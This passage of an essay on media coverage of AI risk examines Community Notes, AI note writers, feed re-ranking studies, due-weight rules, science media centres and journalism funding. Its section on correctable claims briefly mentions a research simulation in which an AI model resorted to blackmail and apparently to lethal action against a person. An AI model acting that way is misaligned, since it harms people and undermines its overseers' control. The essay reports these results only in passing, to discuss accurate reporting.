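More recent figures also show long delays. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, although an average post gets half its reposts within 6.25 hours. For health claims, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that volunteers took a median of 10.4 hours to write the first note and another 7.2 to reach a verdict. About 88% of those notes never got enough votes for a verdict.

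This may explain two results that seem to conflict. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), one team found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, but later found that they had no effect on engagement with misinformation. Notes could work well on the posts that get them and still make little difference overall if most misleading posts get no note or get one too late.

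X has tried to speed up Community Notes by letting AI systems write notes, while people still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after this began. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, so they are assessing their own product. They also acknowledge that raters' time is limited. Of the notes still awaiting a verdict, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings that a note needs in practice to be displayed. AI can shorten the wait for a note to be written much more easily than the wait for people to rate it.

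AI note writers create a conflict of interest when the subject is AI risk. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's writer, which uses its Grok models, produced 52% of the notes that X displayed. Some posts about AI risk concern Grok or SpaceXAI's competitors. Human raters can reject a slanted note, but they can't rate one that the system never proposed.

Notes also give speakers little reason to be careful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, reports that people lose no meaningful number of followers after their posts receive a note, and that notes increase anger in replies by 13%. A creator who exaggerates an experiment may therefore keep their audience even after a note corrects the post.

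### What a note can correct in the AI debate

Some common errors about AI risk are easy to check, and they run in both directions.

| Claim in a post | What a note could say |
|---|---|
| An AI model tried to kill a real person | It happened in a simulation, which the paper describes |
| Hubinger puts the risk of extinction "this decade" at over 10% | His estimate covers the next ten years |
| Most AI researchers expect AI to kill everyone | The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey is 10% |
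| No serious AI researcher fears extinction | Hinton and Bengio both do |
| The chance of extinction is 10% | Nothing that settles whether the figure is right |

A note on the last claim could describe how widely researchers' estimates vary. This would help readers understand expert opinion, but it wouldn't show that the person who said 10% was wrong. A note that called the figure absurd would only be a reply that looks more official.

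Raters don't always keep to this distinction. When Arora and colleagues examined 353 claims that had received a helpful note, they discarded some because the posts argued for something without any factual content. X does screen for opinion when it admits a new AI writer, using a model that predicts whether notes address a post's claims without editorialising.

Requiring approval from both sides can also keep accurate notes from being shown. Suppose a note points out that the researchers in the blackmail experiment deliberately closed off the model's easier options. The note is accurate, but raters worried about AI might see it as an attempt to dismiss the result and vote it down. Organised groups can also exploit the requirement by building up a record of disagreement and then approving the same note. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X's defences include a check for groups of raters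 who act together.

Other platforms could reuse a good note. Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky, a smaller network, for the claims behind 340 sets of notes on X and found 140 of them. Nearly half of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after the note was ready. Their automated system for matching notes to posts was right about 73% of the time, so a person would still need to check its matches. But false stories about AI experiments tend to be repeated, and the second platform could start from an existing note.

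### Experiments that re-ranked people's feeds

Notes don't change the order of the feed. To test the effects of a different order, researchers have used browser extensions that rearrange posts before the user sees them, which doesn't require the platform's permission.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence. Without removing any posts, a browser extension moved those with at least four of these signs far down the feed for some participants and added more such posts for others.

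People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about two and a half degrees colder. Those who saw fewer also reported less anger while scrolling, though this effect had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used the site or how much they liked or shared posts.

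A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such effects last. Researchers tried five ranking methods, three of them chosen through a competition, on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. On average, the methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term rise in American polarization, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year.

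The method had only small downsides for the platforms. Participants spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, especially when the method added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

The method closest to bridging-based ranking did less well than this average suggests. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. It had no statistically significant effect on polarization, and it reduced the time people spent on X. Only two methods had a significant effect on polarization. One added reputable news, and the other promoted constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage. Promoting constructive posts without demoting anything had no clear effect.

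Re-ranking may also improve people's feelings without improving their beliefs. Stray and colleagues found no improvement in knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained more of it. If the same held for posts about AI, re-ranking might make doomers and sceptics dislike one another less but leave both as badly informed as before.

Ranking by approval from both sides could make the AI debate shallower. A bland post about opportunities and challenges, which almost everyone would approve of, would outrank a detailed argument from Yudkowsky or LeCun that pleased one side and irritated the other. A platform that cared about depth would do better to promote posts that give reasons and answer objections, whichever side they support. Some evidence suggests readers would like this. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) reports that putting constructive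 and curious comments first made readers find a discussion more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. Nobody seems to have tried this with arguments about AI and then tested what people had learned.

Small changes can also have large side effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that altered at most one in 400 recommendations on a video platform. Total use rose by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15%, because the recommender system adapted to the change. A platform that promotes careful videos about AI should therefore check what else its users start watching.

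### Rules on due weight

Editors can decide how much space each view deserves without waiting for a platform to act. The BBC's treatment of climate change is the usual precedent. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed its science coverage for the BBC Trust, then its governing body, and concluded that the BBC gave too much attention to marginal opinions. But in 2017 Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer, made false claims about climate science on the radio programme Today, and the regulator Ofcom later ruled that the presenter had not challenged them sufficiently. In September 2018 the BBC's director of news, Fran Unsworth, told staff that they didn't need a climate change denier to balance a story.

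The same guidance still allowed sceptics to take part in debates about how fast and how severely the climate would change, or about what governments should do. This exception is more relevant to AI than the rule is, because AI researchers have no comparable consensus on extinction. A newsroom that copied the BBC's rule to ban either doomers or sceptics would be misusing it.

The rule does fit questions of fact. No broadcaster needs one guest to deny that the blackmail experiment took place, or another to claim that it involved a real executive. For forecasts, an AI version of the rule might require anyone who reports a probability to say whose it is, what event and period it covers, and roughly how common such estimates are among experts. An editor enforcing this would have caught the Los Angeles Times' "this decade" and asked the Washington Post for a source for its sentence about most experts.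 The requirement would add a sentence or two to each article and sometimes weaken a headline.

Such a rule works only if somebody keeps the survey figures up to date. A newsroom that kept relying on one old survey could give opinions that experts had since abandoned the weight due to current ones.

### Experts on call

Reporters on short deadlines often quote whoever they can reach. Science media centres try to improve on this. The first, founded in London in 2002, collects comments from researchers when a science story breaks and sends them to journalists to use for free. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, the London centre sent out reactions from academics.

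This makes it easier for reporters to be accurate, but it also gives the centre a great deal of influence over who counts as an expert. On most subjects, a respected specialist will give roughly the view of the field. But on extinction, a centre that called only safety researchers would produce more alarming quotations than one that called only machine learning professors, even if it didn't intend to slant the coverage.

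A centre could reduce the problem by keeping a list of researchers and their published or stated estimates. A journalist who asked for four comments would then get one from each quarter of the range, with a note explaining the selection. Universities and donors would have to pay for the staff, and researchers would have to answer calls at inconvenient times. The centre would also need to limit how much money it accepted from AI companies and from safety groups, or each would soon accuse it of working for the other.

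### The Tarbell Center

Another way to improve coverage is to pay for more reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, gives grants for individual stories and runs a fellowship that has placed early-career journalists in newsrooms including Bloomberg, Time, NBC News and The Verge. It also publishes Transformer, which reported on the Berkeley bootcamp for creators.

Donors can pay for reporting on AI that advertisers won't. In *The case for journalism on AI*, a member of Tarbell's staff argues that revenue from clicks often doesn't reward in-depth reporting, and cites a colleague's estimate that only about 20 journalists in the world cover AI full-time. But some of Tarbell's donors have strong views about AI. They include the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing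 Fund, which supports many projects on AI risk, gave Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

The dispute became public in late 2025. NBC News had published a Tarbell fellow's report that OpenAI was making legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute both funded Tarbell and featured in the story. NBC then added a disclosure. OpenAI's complaint was about who had paid for the reporting, not its accuracy, but NBC should still have disclosed the connection without being asked.

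Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, whose title refers to the average grant per article, goes much further. It calls the centre an influence operation and blames it for coverage that treats AI like a horror film. Despite the rhetoric, it makes a reasonable argument that the commentator Stephen Downes also makes. A funder that chooses which reporters and stories to pay for has already influenced the news, even if it never reads a draft.

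Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replies that a strict firewall separates the funding from the journalism, and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. People at several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. These safeguards address the accusation that donors dictate stories, but not the argument about selection. Tani credits the fellows with real scoops, including some that were positive about AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but thinks editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by a group with a point of view.

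Dossier's larger claim looks weak. Extinction was a rare topic in the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected up to October 2024, so neither Tarbell nor anyone else had filled the press with stories about it by then. The fellowship could still have changed coverage in participating newsrooms, especially since that date.

*The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, proposes testing whether Tarbell would fund a writer who is optimistic about AI, and predicts that it would refuse. A single refusal would prove little, because the pitch might be bad. Tarbell could provide better evidence by publishing its judges' scores for all pitches, with names removed. Outsiders could then see whether optimistic pitches scored lower than equally good pessimistic ones.

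Outsiders could also measure the coverage itself. Suppose 7% of a newsroom's AI articles mention extinction before a fellow arrives and 12% afterwards, while the share in similar newsrooms without fellows rises from 7% to 10%. The fellowship would account for about two points of the five-point rise. Even this might be an overestimate, since editors who already want more stories about AI's dangers may be more willing to host a fellow.

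More coverage of extinction would be worse coverage only if it was also less accurate. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each article could count its errors and check how it described expert opinion. If fellows' articles were more alarming but as accurate as their colleagues', the donors would have bought attention for their subject. If the fellows' articles were also less accurate, the critics would have a more serious complaint.

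The same tests would work for OpenAI's grants to news organizations. The company agreed to fund four local newsrooms at Axios, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). It has also promised the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, another $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). These grants don't pay for coverage of AI, so they influence the choice of stories less directly than Tarbell's do. But a newsroom that depends on OpenAI has some reason to cover the company less critically, and comparing its coverage before and after the grant would show whether it does.

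### Who would have to act

| Remedy | Who would have to act | What it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on false claims | Platforms and volunteers | About 5% of the views of a noted post; volunteers' time |
| Re-ranked feeds | Platforms | Seconds of use per person per day, and some complaints |
| Due-weight rules | Editors and broadcasters | Training, longer articles and some lost clicks |
| Experts on call | Universities, donors and researchers | Salaries, and interruptions at short notice |
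| Fellowships | Donors and host newsrooms | Salaries for donors; some readers' trust for newsrooms |

The cost to platforms is larger than it looks, because if every Facebook user spent 22 fewer seconds a day there, a great many advertisements would go unseen. X has less reason not to change its ranking, since people in the experiment used it more. But its owner also runs an AI company, and users might reasonably object to that company deciding which arguments about AI are constructive. X could partly meet this objection by letting users choose among ranking methods written by outsiders.

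Due-weight rules need the fewest people to agree. An editor could adopt one this week, and reporters would only have to add a sentence whenever they write "10%".
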